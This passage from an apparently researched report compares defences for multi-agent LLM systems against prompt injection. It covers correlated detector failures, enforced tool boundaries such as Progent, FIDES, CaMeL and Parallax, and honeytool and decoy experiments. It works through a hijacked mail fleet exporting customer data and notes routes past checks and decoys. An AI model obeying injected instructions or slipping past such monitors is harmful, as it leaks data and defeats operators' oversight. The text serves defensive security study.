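The first term is the product of the two miss rates, and the second corrects for overlap. For two layers that each miss 10% of attacks, the product is 1% and the square root in the second term is 9%. Both layers miss 1% of attacks when r = 0, and 4.6% (1% + 0.4 × 9%) when r = 0.4.

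| Correlation of errors (r) | Missed by both, per 1,000 attacks | Share of the first layer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90% |
| 0.2 | 28 | 72% |
| 0.4 | 46 | 54% |
| 0.8 | 82 | 18% |
| 1 | 100 | 0% |

At r = 0.4, the second layer still cuts the leak by more than half, from 10% to 4.6%. Alotaibi and Ahmed make the general point that an extra layer helps whenever it blocks anything the first lets through. Layering is therefore still useful, but an operator who assumed independence would expect a leak of 1% and get more than four times as much. If every hostile email were a fresh random draw, an attacker would need about 69 emails for an even chance of getting one past both layers at r = 0, but only about 15 at r = 0.4.

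A correlation between two layers' misses can look modest even when the overlap is complete. If one layer misses 10% of attacks and another misses 50%, the correlation can't exceed one third, and at that value the weaker layer misses everything the stronger one misses, so it adds nothing to the stack. Yang (2026) therefore reports each correlation alongside its highest possible value in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, a study of checks on agents' actions.

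The formula also assumes that both layers receive the same input. In a real stack, an earlier layer may strip or rewrite text before a later one processes it. With three or more layers, the correlations between pairs are not enough to calculate how often all of them fail.

### The beta factor

Engineers who design safety equipment often use a simpler measure of overlap, called the beta factor. Rausand's lecture slides, *Common Cause Failures*, define it as the fraction of a component's failures that are common-cause failures, in which one condition makes several supposedly separate components fail.

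If two layers each miss 10% of attacks and the beta factor is 10%, one percentage point of each layer's misses comes from the shared cause and the other nine are independent. Both layers would miss the same attack about 1.8% of the time, with 1% due to the shared cause and 0.8% (9% × 9%) due to coincidence. Adding three more layers of the same kind would nearly eliminate the coincidences but leave the shared 1% unchanged. All five layers would still miss just over 1% of attacks, compared with 0.001% if they were fully independent.

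IEC 61508, an international safety standard, estimates the beta factor with a checklist of about 40 yes-or-no questions, such as whether components are physically separated and whether different staff maintain them. For sensors, the estimate falls between 1% and 10%. Applying that range to detectors built on language models would be unwise. A leak of 4.6% from two layers that each miss 10% corresponds to a beta factor of a little over 40%.

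The model is also crude because it assumes that a shared cause disables every component at once. It can't represent a phrase that defeats three detectors built on language models but has no effect on a network rule. Rausand also points out that, because the model holds the total failure rate fixed, reducing shared failures appears to increase independent ones. The beta factor is most useful as a reminder that adding layers of the same kind may not reduce the leak below a certain level.

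### What the detectors in a fleet may share

Rausand separates the root cause of a failure, which explains why one component failed, from the coupling factor, which explains why several did. Looking for coupling factors amounts to looking for similarities. In the fleet that handles customer mail, there are several:

- **Base model.** If the reader, the reviewer and the LLM judge all run on the same model, wording that deceives one may deceive the others.
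- **Training data.** Two classifiers that learned from the same collection of known injections may both be weak against anything the collection lacks.
- **Text.** The planner and the check on its incoming messages both work from the reader's summary, not the original email. Rausand gives a physical equivalent, in which two pressure sensors draw on one pipe connection and solids clog it.
- **Vendor.** If one company supplies several detectors, a faulty update can weaken them all on the same day.
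- **Policy.** If the rules wrongly allow anyone who claims to be an auditor to receive customer data, every layer that applies the rules correctly will let the email through.
- **Hard cases.** A polite, plausible request is difficult to recognise as an attack, whoever built the detector.

Agents can also share infrastructure such as credentials and memory, which matters even when the detectors themselves are sound.

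These causes are hard to tell apart. Alotaibi and Ahmed studied defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce material it would normally refuse. Most of their seven safeguards shared no training data, but nearly all depended in some way on the model they protected. Such a model's safety behaviour is concentrated in the first few words of its answer, so a prompt that gets the model past those words may also mislead several safeguards that rely on its reactions. Alotaibi and Ahmed treat this as a hypothesis to test, because hard cases, the choice of test prompts or a shared grading method could also explain why the safeguards' failures are correlated.

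If the detectors fail together because they share a base model, the company can move its reviewer to a different one. It will gain much less from paying for a second vendor if they fail together because some requests are hard for any reader.

### Attackers look for the overlap

A correlation is an average over a set of attacks that a tester chooses in advance, but an attacker is free to send only the attacks that work.

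In the earlier example of 1,000 hostile emails, 100 were disguised as routine requests, and about 3% of the batch got past both detectors. An attacker who discovers that disguise works will send only disguised emails. Each detector then misses 55% of them, and about 30% get past both, almost ten times the earlier rate, although neither detector has changed. The correlation between the detectors' errors, meanwhile, falls from 0.25 to zero, because their errors on disguised emails are independent. A low correlation therefore doesn't make stacked detectors effective if both are weak against the attack in use.

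Attackers may not have to defeat the layers one at a time. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite work by Biggio and co-workers on combined classifiers, in which an attacker who targets a property that all the classifiers share can defeat them all with no more effort than defeating one. Yang's correlations come from a fixed set of actions that nobody had adapted to the defences, and Yang warns operators not to treat the correlations as protection against an attacker who aims for the cases that every layer misses.

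Alotaibi and Ahmed also summarise two studies of attackers who adapt. Nasr and colleagues (2025), among others, found that defences that looked robust against a fixed set of attacks failed once the attacker optimised against them. McKenzie and colleagues (2026) defeated an entire pipeline of safeguards.

Even if an attacker can beat each layer separately, there may be no single attack that gets past them all. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's example, writing a prompt in fluent prose can get it past a filter that looks for odd strings of text, but doesn't help it past a classifier that judges meaning. The average correlation can therefore make the stack look weaker or stronger than it is, and the only direct way to learn what an attacker can achieve is to attack the assembled stack.

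An attacker also needs feedback to adapt. The sender of the invoice email knows it worked if the customer table arrives, but learns little if nothing does. However, if the company bought its detectors from a vendor that sells to anyone, the attacker can buy them too and practice against them in private.

### Choosing layers that fail for different reasons

Supporters of layering can accept all of this and reply that it is an argument about which layers to choose. Eckhardt and Lee's result describes programs picked at random from one population, but an operator does not have to pick detectors at random. The two also acknowledged that two particular programs might fail on entirely different inputs.

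Littlewood and Strigini describe several ways to make layers less likely to fail together. Separation isolates components from common sources of trouble, such as a shared power supply. Forced diversity makes the components work differently, for instance by requiring programmers to use different algorithms. Tailored diversity goes further by making each layer especially strong against the attacks most likely to get past the others. Ideally, each layer catches exactly what the others miss, which is better than having layers that fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini cite an experiment in which combined methods of finding software faults did better than they would have if each had missed faults independently.

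In the email example, the company could replace its second detector with a rule that blocks mail to addresses not already on file. Suppose the rule misses 15% of attacks because some attackers have found a way to use an address on file. Alone, it performs worse than the detector it replaces, which missed 10%. But the rule doesn't depend on the email's wording, so it misses the same share of crude and disguised attacks. Together, the rule and the remaining detector miss 1.5% of the batch, less than half of what the two detectors missed. If the attacker sends only disguised emails, they miss about 8% instead of 30%.

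Littlewood and Strigini noted that the two detectors that perform best on their own are not necessarily the best pair. They recommended measuring detectors separately for each type of attack, because a single average hides the differences between attack types that determine how well two detectors combine. Yang measured substantial correlation between pairs of LLM judges and almost none between a judge and a set of fixed rules, which fits this advice.

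Sceptics answer that different designs are not evidence of different errors. Alotaibi and Ahmed complain that researchers studying combined safeguards usually infer that the safeguards make different errors from their different designs, without measuring the errors. Very low joint miss rates are also hard to verify. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software requires.

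The address rule's advantage also depends on how hard it is for an attacker to use an approved address. If the attacker takes over the mailbox of a supplier already on file, the rule stops none of the emails sent from it, and the remaining detector misses 55% of the disguised ones. But the attacker now has to break into a mailbox as well as find the right wording, and disguising the email better does not help with the break-in.

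## The case for an enforced boundary outside the model

A rule that blocks email to unfamiliar addresses works without detecting an attack, and it would hold even if all four agents in the mail fleet were following the attacker's instructions. If the tool agent has no way to send the customer table out of the company, the theft fails even if nobody notices the attempt. Some security researchers conclude that an operator should set limits like these first and treat detectors as a supplement.

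Fokou (2026) argues in *PARALLAX* that safety training, written instructions and output filters improve a model's judgement but do not constrain what it can do. Fokou compares relying on them to asking computer users to follow a security policy that the operating system doesn't enforce.

### Removing one of three abilities

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is the simplest proposal of this kind. Until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these abilities in any one session:

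- processing untrustworthy input;
- access to sensitive systems or private data;
- changing the state of a system or communicating externally.

An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for instance with a person approving its actions. Meta based the rule on a policy for the Chromium browser and on what the developer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta".

A company that handles complaints by email can't refuse mail from strangers or do without its customer database, so it has to restrict outgoing communication. It can let the agents write only to addresses already on file, or have a person check every message to anyone else. Either restriction keeps the customer data inside the company even if instructions hidden in white text hijack the agent that reads the email.

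Checking each agent against the rule separately can miss a violation by the fleet. Suppose the reader opens outside email but cannot use the database, while the tool agent can use the database and send mail but never opens an email. Each agent complies on its own, but together they have all three abilities, because the reader's summary carries the attacker's request to the tool agent. The operator therefore has to count abilities across the whole fleet, or treat any message based on an outside email as untrusted input.

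### Limiting each tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool gate with finer limits, which checks calls without using a language model. Each rule names a tool, sets conditions on the values passed to it, and either allows or forbids matching calls. Forbidding rules take precedence, and Progent blocks any call that no rule covers.

Each task needs different rules, and writing them all by hand would be impractical. Progent has a language model write them from the user's request, before any outside material arrives. For an invoice dispute, the rules might let the agents look up one customer's invoices and email that customer. When the hijacked planner tries to run a full export, no rule matches, so Progent blocks the call and returns an error message that lets the agents continue working on the dispute.

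Agents sometimes discover partway through a task that they need another tool, so the language model can also propose changes to the rules. By then it may have read the white paragraph, and it might propose allowing the export. Progent passes each proposal to a solver, a program that can settle a logical question for all possible values at once. If A(P) is the set of calls that the current policy P allows, and P′ is the proposed policy, the solver checks whether:

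A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A solver checks whether the new policy allows anything that the old one didn't. If it doesn't, the change takes effect automatically. Any other change needs approval. Without approval, the agents' permissions can therefore only shrink, a property that Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text in a tool's results could cause Progent's updates to loosen its rules by accident, and the solver's check addresses that weakness.

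On the AgentDojo benchmark, attacks on an agent running GPT-4o succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence and 1.0% with Progent. On the ASB benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these tests, Shi and colleagues simulated a careless user who approves every expansion of the policy, so the solver's check stopped nothing. The improvement came from rules that a language model wrote and ordinary software enforced. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded, and only 6% of updates were expansions. Shi and colleagues also tested a coordinator with six specialist agents under one shared policy, and Progent stopped more than 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

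Progent assumes that the user's request is honest, but in the mail fleet each task starts with an email from a stranger. The company would have to base the policy on its own standing instructions and on facts it can verify, such as which account the sender's address belongs to.

### Tracking where data came from

Progent checks the values in a call but not their origin. An invoice number looks the same whether an employee or an attacker supplied it. Information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s, tracks origin by labeling data and passing the labels on to anything computed from it.

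Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) applied the technique to agents in FIDES, a system they built at Microsoft and describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. FIDES labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. When it combines several pieces, the result is trusted only if all of them were, and only people who may read every piece may read the result. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

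FIDES checks these labels before each tool call. A call with real consequences can run only if trusted data led to it, and a call that sends data can run only if every recipient may read that data. An operator can relax the trust requirement for part of a call, for example by requiring a trusted recipient but accepting untrusted text in the message.

If the planner read the complaint directly, its whole context would become untrusted and FIDES would refuse most of what it tried next. FIDES therefore hides untrusted text from it:

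1. FIDES stores the body of the email in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name.
2. The planner asks an isolated model, which has no tools, to classify the email. The isolated model has to pick from a fixed list, such as "invoice dispute", "address change" and "other".
3. The planner reads the answer and looks up the sender's invoices.
4. The isolated model drafts a reply, which FIDES also stores in a variable. The planner sends the reply to the customer's address on file without reading it.

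The white paragraph can make the isolated model choose the wrong category or write a bad draft. It can't add an export to the plan, because the planner never reads it. The category comes from untrusted text, but Costa and colleagues let a policy accept such answers because a choice from a short list leaves little room for an instruction. If the planner opens the email anyway, FIDES blocks the export and the outgoing message. The rule on recipients alone would stop the message, since the attacker is not among the people who may read the customer table.

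In a fleet, messages between agents would have to carry the labels. Otherwise the planner would receive the reader agent's summary as trusted internal text.

Debenedetti and colleagues presented a related system, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL derives the sequence of tool calls from the trusted request alone, according to *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026). For a complaint, the sequence might be a short program that takes the invoice number from the email, fetches that invoice and replies to the customer. The email can supply values to the program but cannot add steps. CaMeL also tracks which data influenced each value and checks this against a policy before a call runs. If the white paragraph replaces the invoice number with another customer's, the plan stays the same, so the policy has to prevent that invoice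 from going to the wrong person.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) identifies CaMeL and FIDES as versions of Willison's "Dual LLM" pattern, which keeps untrusted data away from the model that plans. CaMeL fixes the sequence of calls in advance, while a FIDES planner chooses each step as it goes and can read untrusted data if it gives up some permissions.

### Separating the model from its tools

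Parallax, Fokou's design, separates the part of the system that reasons from the part that acts. The language model runs in a process that cannot open files, run commands or use the network except to reach the model's own service. It can only send proposed actions to a second process, called the engine, which checks them and carries them out. OpenSSH, a widely used remote-login program, similarly separates the part that handles outside input from the part that holds privileges.

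The engine checks proposals in up to four tiers:

- **Tier 0:** Fixed rules allow an action, deny it or pass it on, depending on its type and target.
- **Tier 1:** A pattern matcher and a small trained classifier examine the action, and either can block it.
- **Tier 2:** A separate language model judges the action without access to the conversation or the task, which makes it harder to manipulate.
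- **Tier 3:** A person decides, and the engine treats five minutes without an answer as a refusal.

If a check breaks down, the engine blocks the action. The engine also labels data by sensitivity and saves a copy of a file before an agent overwrites or deletes it. In a fleet, each agent runs in its own closed environment, and its proposals go through the same checks. When one agent passes a task to another, no prior approval comes with it.

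When the tool agent proposes to export the customer table, a Tier 0 rule can deny the request. Without such a rule, the pattern matcher may not flag the query because it looks routine, and the Tier 2 model may be unable to tell an attacker from an auditor because its input doesn't include the task. The engine can still use the sensitivity label to stop restricted data from being sent over the network.

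Parallax is an enforced boundary with layers of detectors inside it. A hijacked agent can't bypass the checks, but two of the four tiers of checks depend on trained models, and the fixed policy rules stopped only about 15% of the attacks in Fokou's own tests.

### What each design enforces

Qu and colleagues propose four properties an agent system needs for its actions to reflect what the user intended. Three of them are instruction integrity, which means that every action traces back to an authenticated user; data flow integrity, which means that data goes only where its origin permits; and tool integrity, which means that tools do exactly what they are described as doing.

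Judgement integrity concerns the decisions an agent makes about material it has to read. Qu and colleagues write J(q, d) for the agent's decision, given a request q and outside data d. If an attacker adds some text δ that has no bearing on the correct answer, the decision should stay the same:

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

For instance, a customer might write in a complaint that leading consumer lawyers consider this the clearest overcharge they have ever seen. The claim does not change the invoice, so it should not affect the refund.

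They rated CaMeL and Progent against all four properties. (Dawn Song is an author of both this comparison and *Progent*.)

| Property | How the mail fleet could violate it | CaMeL | Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction integrity | It exports the table because an email says to | Enforced | Partly enforced |
| Data flow integrity | It puts customer records in a message to an outsider | Enforced | Enforced where a rule covers it |
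| Judgement integrity | It grants a refund because of irrelevant rhetoric | Not enforced | Not enforced |
| Tool integrity | Its email tool secretly copies messages to an attacker | Not enforced | Not enforced |

Qu and colleagues name FIDES alongside CaMeL as a design that can strongly enforce instruction integrity, though they don't rate it separately. They don't discuss Parallax, which checks what an action would do but not who asked for it, so an injected instruction to do something ordinary would pass.

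Judgement integrity is the hardest of the four to enforce. A system can prevent an email from influencing which tools an agent uses, but the agent must read a complaint to decide whether it is justified. Tool integrity is also difficult to enforce, because a sandbox can limit what a malicious tool reaches but can't stop it from misusing the access it needs for its work.

### The cost in completed tasks

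Costa and colleagues measured how many AgentDojo tasks a GPT-4o agent completed when nobody was attacking it. They compared FIDES with an ordinary planner, with and without enforcement of the label rules.

| Type of task | Ordinary planner, no enforcement | Ordinary planner, enforcement | FIDES, enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
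| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20% | 47.6% |

Average completion across the four types fell from 84% to 42% when the ordinary planner had to obey the rules, and to 50% with FIDES under the same rules. By hiding untrusted text, FIDES therefore recovered about 8 of the 42 percentage points lost.

Some of the loss came from GPT-4o mixing up variable names and making unnecessary calls that lowered its own permissions. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41% with GPT-4o. Both models are old by 2026, and newer ones may do better. But many of the failed banking tasks told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to schedule a payment. The rules are meant to prevent that, so a better model won't complete those tasks unless the operator decides to trust the file.

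Progent caused little loss of this kind in its tests. Shi and colleagues also point out that Progent sits between an existing agent and its tools, whereas CaMeL requires changes inside the agent and FIDES requires data sources to be labeled in advance. But Progent lacks the general data tracking that the other two provide.

By late 2026 the idea had appeared in vendors' advice to customers. OpenAI's August 2026 guide for companies says that a valid credential may let an agent into a system but doesn't determine which actions it is authorised to take. Some enforcement products are also available. NVIDIA's NemoClaw runs agents built with OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, in a sandbox that restricts files, system calls and network traffic. Qu and colleagues judge that it partly protects against malicious tools but offers no protection for the other three properties. It is unclear how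 many companies run their agents behind anything stronger than a sandbox.

### Harm that the rules allow

A boundary lets through every permitted action, including those that serve an attacker. If the mail fleet may issue refunds of up to €200, an attacker can ask for €190. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent doesn't stop attacks that need only the privileges of the legitimate task, such as tricking a shopping agent into preferring the attacker's product. A FIDES operator who accepts untrusted text in messages to trusted recipients faces a similar problem. The white paragraph could, without breaking any rule, have the fleet ask the company's finance staff to change a supplier's bank details, and the staff may well believe the request.

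Policies also have gaps. Fokou's first rules did not protect files that hold passwords and keys, and Fokou added the missing rules only after testing. Qu and colleagues warn that writing policies for every new tool becomes impractical when agents draw on large third-party collections.

Labels cause the same difficulty. With enforcement on, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo that Costa and colleagues judged to be real, whereas 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary planner without enforcement. But they had labeled as untrusted every data field that the benchmark's attacks targeted. A company has to label its data before it learns where attackers will write. Costa and colleagues also mention that a system might relabel a document as trusted once an injection detector has cleared it, in which case the boundary would let through whatever the detector missed.

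Some actions never reach the right check. Parallax examines the command that runs a script but not the script itself, so a hijacked agent can write harmful code to a file and then ask to run it. Progent can run as a proxy without changes to the agent, but it then can't control the agent's built-in tools.

### Whether anyone can audit it

Fokou acknowledges that the engine is the only trusted part of Parallax, and that the whole security model fails if an attacker compromises it. When every agent in a fleet acts through one engine, a flaw there exposes all their tools. The boundary can become the single point of failure that assume-breach design is supposed to avoid.

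Supporters of enforced boundaries reply that people can inspect a small, predictable component in ways they can't inspect a language model. Progent's solver compares two policies for every possible value of a call, which no number of test prompts could do for a model. Costa and colleagues prove that their method can prevent data from flowing directly to someone who isn't allowed to read it, although an observer might still infer something from which tools the agent uses. Each time Parallax starts, the agent's process tries to read and write the host's files, open a forbidden connection and reach the engine's process. If any attempt succeeds, Parallax refuses to run.

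Errors in a rule are also easier to correct than errors in a trained detector. When Fokou found unprotected files, new rules covered them without any change to the engine's code. An operator who retrains a detector to catch one phrase can't be as sure that it will catch the next paraphrase.

The reply is stronger for the rules than for the software around them. The trusted process in Fokou's implementation also runs the tools, automates a browser and hosts a web server, so auditors have much more to examine than a list of rules. Even a perfect audit would show only that the software applies the policy correctly, not that €200 is a sensible limit for refunds.

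### Detectors behind the boundary

Most of these designers still want other layers. Meta calls defence in depth critical and warns that a user may blindly confirm a warning. Shi and colleagues present Progent as one layer among several, and they tested it with models that already resisted most attacks. With Claude Sonnet 4, Progent cut the attack success rate from 6.8% to 0.5%, stopping about 93% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, compared with about 97% for GPT-4o. The attacks that fool a more resistant model may also be slightly harder for the rules to stop, though the remaining rates are too low to support a firm conclusion.

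Supporters of layering already accept rules outside the model, such as the default-deny tool gate in the AWS guidance. The remaining disagreement is mostly about what to build first and how to judge the result. Qu and colleagues object to stacks of sandboxes, scanners and filters whose designers never define what the whole stack should guarantee, because an operator then can't tell which gaps remain.

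For the mail fleet, that objection affects where the company spends its money. Once a rule blocks exports of the customer table, another detector for export attempts adds little protection. A detector for suspicious refunds would be more useful, because the fleet has to be able to issue refunds.

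## Do decoys expose hijacked agents and leave healthy ones alone?

A detector for suspicious refunds has to classify each refund as justified or unjustified, and a well-written complaint can cause an error. A decoy doesn't need that classification, because any use of it suggests a compromise, however reasonable the request seemed.

Operators can put a decoy in an agent's own list of tools to detect whether someone has hijacked the agent. They can also put decoys elsewhere in the company's systems, such as a fake server or login page, to detect an attacking agent that an outsider runs to break in. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, USENIX Security 2025) describes decoys for attacking agents, including honeytokens designed to lure language models and loops that trap them.

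Both uses work only if the hijacked or attacking agent touches the decoy and healthy agents leave it alone.

### Decoys in the tool list

Rassul and Rashid (2026), in *AgentShield*, tested decoys on agents that outsiders try to hijack through indirect prompt injection. Their system checks every tool call before it runs, in three ways:

- Honeytools: the agent's list of tools includes three fakes, named export_all_user_data, exfiltrate_data_to_attacker_server and system_admin_console. Calling one returns an error and raises an alarm.
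- Honeytokens: the agent's surroundings contain five fake credentials, including an API key and an administrator's password. An alarm goes off if one of them appears in a tool call.
- Approved values: the operator lists the bank accounts, email domains and web addresses that the agent may use. Any other value raises an alarm.

Only the honeytools and honeytokens are decoys. The list of approved values works like the rule that stops the mail fleet from writing to unfamiliar addresses.

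Rassul and Rashid ran 512 attacks on each of four models, using the AgentDojo benchmark. AgentShield raised an alarm in about 36% of the runs with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, and in about 26% with Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3. Rassul and Rashid attribute these low rates to the models ignoring most of the injected instructions, which left nothing to detect in those runs. Of the attacks they classed as successful, AgentShield caught 117 of 129 on GPT-4o-mini and all 125 on GPT-5-mini.

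They also ran the benchmark's 97 ordinary tasks five times each without an attack. AgentShield raised no false alarms in those 485 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.8%. All 485 runs used GPT-4o-mini, so they do not show how often the other three models would call a honeytool by mistake.

The decoys contributed little to the detection results:

| Model | Honeytool alarms | Approved-list alarms |
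|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 15 | 120 |
| GPT-5-mini | 59 | 127 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 105 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8 | 106 |

Across the four models, the approved list fired 458 times and the honeytools 82 times. The honeytokens never fired in the standard tests, because the agents worked through tools and didn't browse the files that held the fake credentials. They fired only when Rassul and Rashid ran attacks designed to steal credentials. This breakdown is uncertain, because the paper's text describes honeytools as the main signal on GPT-5-mini, which contradicts the counts in its table.

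An advantage of checking tool calls rather than incoming text is that the language of the attack matters much less. Rassul and Rashid wrote attacks in English, Kurdish, Arabic and a mixture of English and Kurdish, and tested two existing text classifiers on all but the mixture. One classifier flagged 97.5% of harmless Kurdish inputs as attacks. The other caught only about 1% of attacks in any language. AgentShield's alarm rate on GPT-4o-mini ranged from 33% to 45% across the four languages.

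### What counted as a successful attack

The figures of 129 and 125 successful attacks, about a quarter of the 512 runs on each model, don't match the rest of the paper. Rassul and Rashid also report that attacks on the undefended models succeeded 10.0% of the time with GPT-4o-mini, which would be about 51 runs, and 0.0% of the time with GPT-5-mini. If no attack on GPT-5-mini succeeded, AgentShield can't have caught 125 successful ones.

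The two sets of figures may be based on different definitions. Rassul and Rashid define the attack success rate as the share of runs in which the agent carried out the attacker's action, such as sending money to the wrong account. The larger counts may include every run in which the agent began to obey. For example, an agent that calls a honeytool has obeyed the attacker but gets only an error in return.

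The AgentShield paper gives no separate rule for deciding when an agent had obeyed an attack. If the test looked for a suspicious tool or an unapproved value in the agent's calls, the measure is circular, because AgentShield checks for the same things. A detection rate close to 100% would then follow from the definition. The approved list fired 120 and 127 times on the two models, close to the 117 and 125 attacks that AgentShield caught. A circular measure would produce a match like this, but the match doesn't prove that the measure was circular. A tester could avoid the problem by judging success only by the outcome, such as whether the money reached the attacker's account.

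Another test in the same paper is less open to this objection. Rassul and Rashid wrote 48 attacks to evade AgentShield. Some required knowing only that a defence existed, some used the names of the honeytools, and some relied on full knowledge of all three checks. The attacks succeeded in 84 of about 1,700 runs, and this time the counts agree with the reported success rates. AgentShield caught 77 of the 84, including all 43 on GPT-4o-mini. No attack succeeded on GPT-5-mini.

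All seven evasions were on the open models, five on Llama and two on DeepSeek. Llama sometimes put spaces in a bank account number, which defeated an exact-match check. A list that flags every unknown value shouldn't have this weakness, and Rassul and Rashid don't explain why theirs did. DeepSeek put stolen credentials into a password-change field that the check didn't cover. Both gaps are easy to fix once an operator finds them.

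Agents called the honeytools 87 times across Rassul and Rashid's whole test, which included attacks telling the agent to run export_all_user_data. Rassul and Rashid report that agents made these calls even though the attacks warned them that the tools were traps, but the total doesn't show how often agents ignored a warning. It also overstates how often honeytools would catch an attacker who had never heard of them.

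### Attacks that never touch a honeytool

An attack that uses real tools, valid values and approved recipients passes all three of AgentShield's checks, as Rassul and Rashid acknowledge. For example, an attacker who controls an approved supplier's mailbox could have the tool agent send the customer table there without using a decoy. A honeytool helps only if the hijacked agent chooses it over the real tool. The agent might do so if the instruction says "export the customers" without naming a tool, but an attacker can prevent this by naming the real one.

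Rassul and Rashid tried to extend detection beyond the decoys by training a classifier on the agents' behaviour. It used 30 features, such as the number of tool calls and whether the agent gathered data before changing anything. Runs in which an agent called a honeytool served as the examples of compromise, so nobody had to label them by hand. The classifier achieved an F1 score of 0.996, and 0.990 on models it had not been trained on. However, the compromised runs in the test had also triggered a decoy, so the scores don't show whether the classifier would recognise a hijacked agent that had avoided the decoys.

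Other honeytool designs have less evidence behind them. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) proposes fake tools with names such as admin_shell and sudo_execute_raw, and claims "one hundred percent precision", arguing that no honest request leads to them. The evidence is 20 unit tests, which check that the software recognises honeytool calls in several formats. They don't test whether hijacked agents make such calls or whether healthy ones avoid them. The detector also raises an alarm when incoming text merely mentions one of the names, so an engineer's email about a genuine tool called admin_shell would set it off.

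HoneyMCP, an open-source package, adds "ghost tools" to servers that use the Model Context Protocol. Its fake "get" tools are meant to catch data theft, and its fake "set" tools to catch injected instructions. Niv Rabin of the security company CyberArk proposed decoy tools in 2025, but Rassul and Rashid note that he didn't test them against indirect prompt injection. InfoQ's *How CyberArk Protects AI Agents with Instruction Detectors and History-Aware Validation* (2026) reports that his team has since developed a layered pipeline that treats all text entering an agent's context as untrusted until it is checked.

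A less suspicious name for a decoy tool may catch more hijacked agents but also cause more false alarms. A healthy agent is unlikely to call exfiltrate_data_to_attacker_server, but a hijacked one may avoid it too, since the attacker's instruction will usually present the theft as routine work. Both are more likely to call export_all_user_data. No task in AgentDojo needs such a tool, but a manager at a real company might well ask for a backup of the customer records.

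### Decoys that an attacker can walk past

A decoy elsewhere in the company's systems is useful only if an attacking agent visits it. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) built a small web service with synthetic records and one deliberate flaw, a debugging page that revealed the real access key. Language-model agents then tried to export the records.

In the first of four studies, a model with 9.7 billion parameters attacked the service three times. The first session had no decoys. The second had a backup file with a canary credential and a fake internal interface, and in the third the fake interface kept offering further pages to read. In both sessions with decoys, the agent took the real key from the debugging page and exported the records in six requests without opening any decoy. It failed only in the session without decoys, where it found the key but kept trying the wrong address until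 time ran out. Three sessions are too few for a comparison, but they show that an agent with a working route may ignore decoys.

Ghifiardi then moved the bait onto the route. In the second study, a model with 4 billion parameters attacked 60 times, with 20 sessions under each of three conditions:

| Debugging page | Sessions in which the agent exported the records | Sessions in which the system revoked its access |
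|---|---|---|
| Reveals the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Reveals a canary credential | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Removing the leak stopped every export. Adding the canary credential let the system identify the attacker and cut off its access in 19 sessions. In the remaining session, the agent read the bait but tried a different, invalid credential.

Ghifiardi concludes that closing the weakness prevented the exports and that the decoy helped by detecting the attacker. That is a fair reading of the results, but the experiment could not have shown any extra prevention from the decoy, because there were no exports left to prevent. A better test would use a service with a second flaw unknown to its operator, where revoking the attacker's access might stop it before it found that flaw.

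The study was also limited to two small models and one target, and its instructions told the agent where to find the debugging page and the export address. An operator has to find a leak before replacing it with bait. For weaknesses nobody has found, the operator has to guess where an attacker will look.

### Keeping attackers away from the real target

Three other 2026 studies measured whether more elaborate decoys protected a real target that was still exploitable. *AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026) placed a fake web address beside a vulnerable one. Replies from the fake address adapt to the attacking agent's behaviour and eventually ask for the agent's own API key.

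In *AgentSnare*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a fake computer that expands as the attacking agent explores it. When the agent looks somewhere new, a small language model generates files or database records to put there. Ordinary software checks that they fit what the agent has already seen and stores them, so they are still there if the agent returns.

In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) had a language model read an application's source code and plan decoys before any attack. When a client uses a decoy, or sends a recognisable attack to a part of the application the plan had marked as risky, a router starts sending all of that client's requests to an isolated copy of the application.

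The table shows how often attackers compromised the real target. For AgentSnare, each case is one model attacking one application, with three attempts allowed. ARTEX is an attack framework that criminals and spies used in real intrusions in 2026.

| Defence and attacker | No defence | Fixed decoys only | Full defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentTrap, eight attack frameworks | 46 of 48 | 44 of 48 | 38 of 48 |
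| AgentSnare, four models | 29 of 60 | 29 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Roh and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 | 26 of 40 | Not tested | 5 of 40 |
| Roh and colleagues, ARTEX | 20 of 40 | Not tested | 0 of 40 |
| Roh and colleagues, ARTEX on new tasks | 15 of 20 | Not tested | 0 of 20 |

Fixed decoys made little or no difference in the studies that tested them alone. In the AgentSnare experiment, agents ignored six of the 13 fixed decoys because these were unrelated to what the agent was trying at the time. The agents investigated five others but gave up after one or two checks. The last two failed because the agents already had a working attack on the real target. These results support Ghifiardi's observation that an agent has little reason to leave a promising route.

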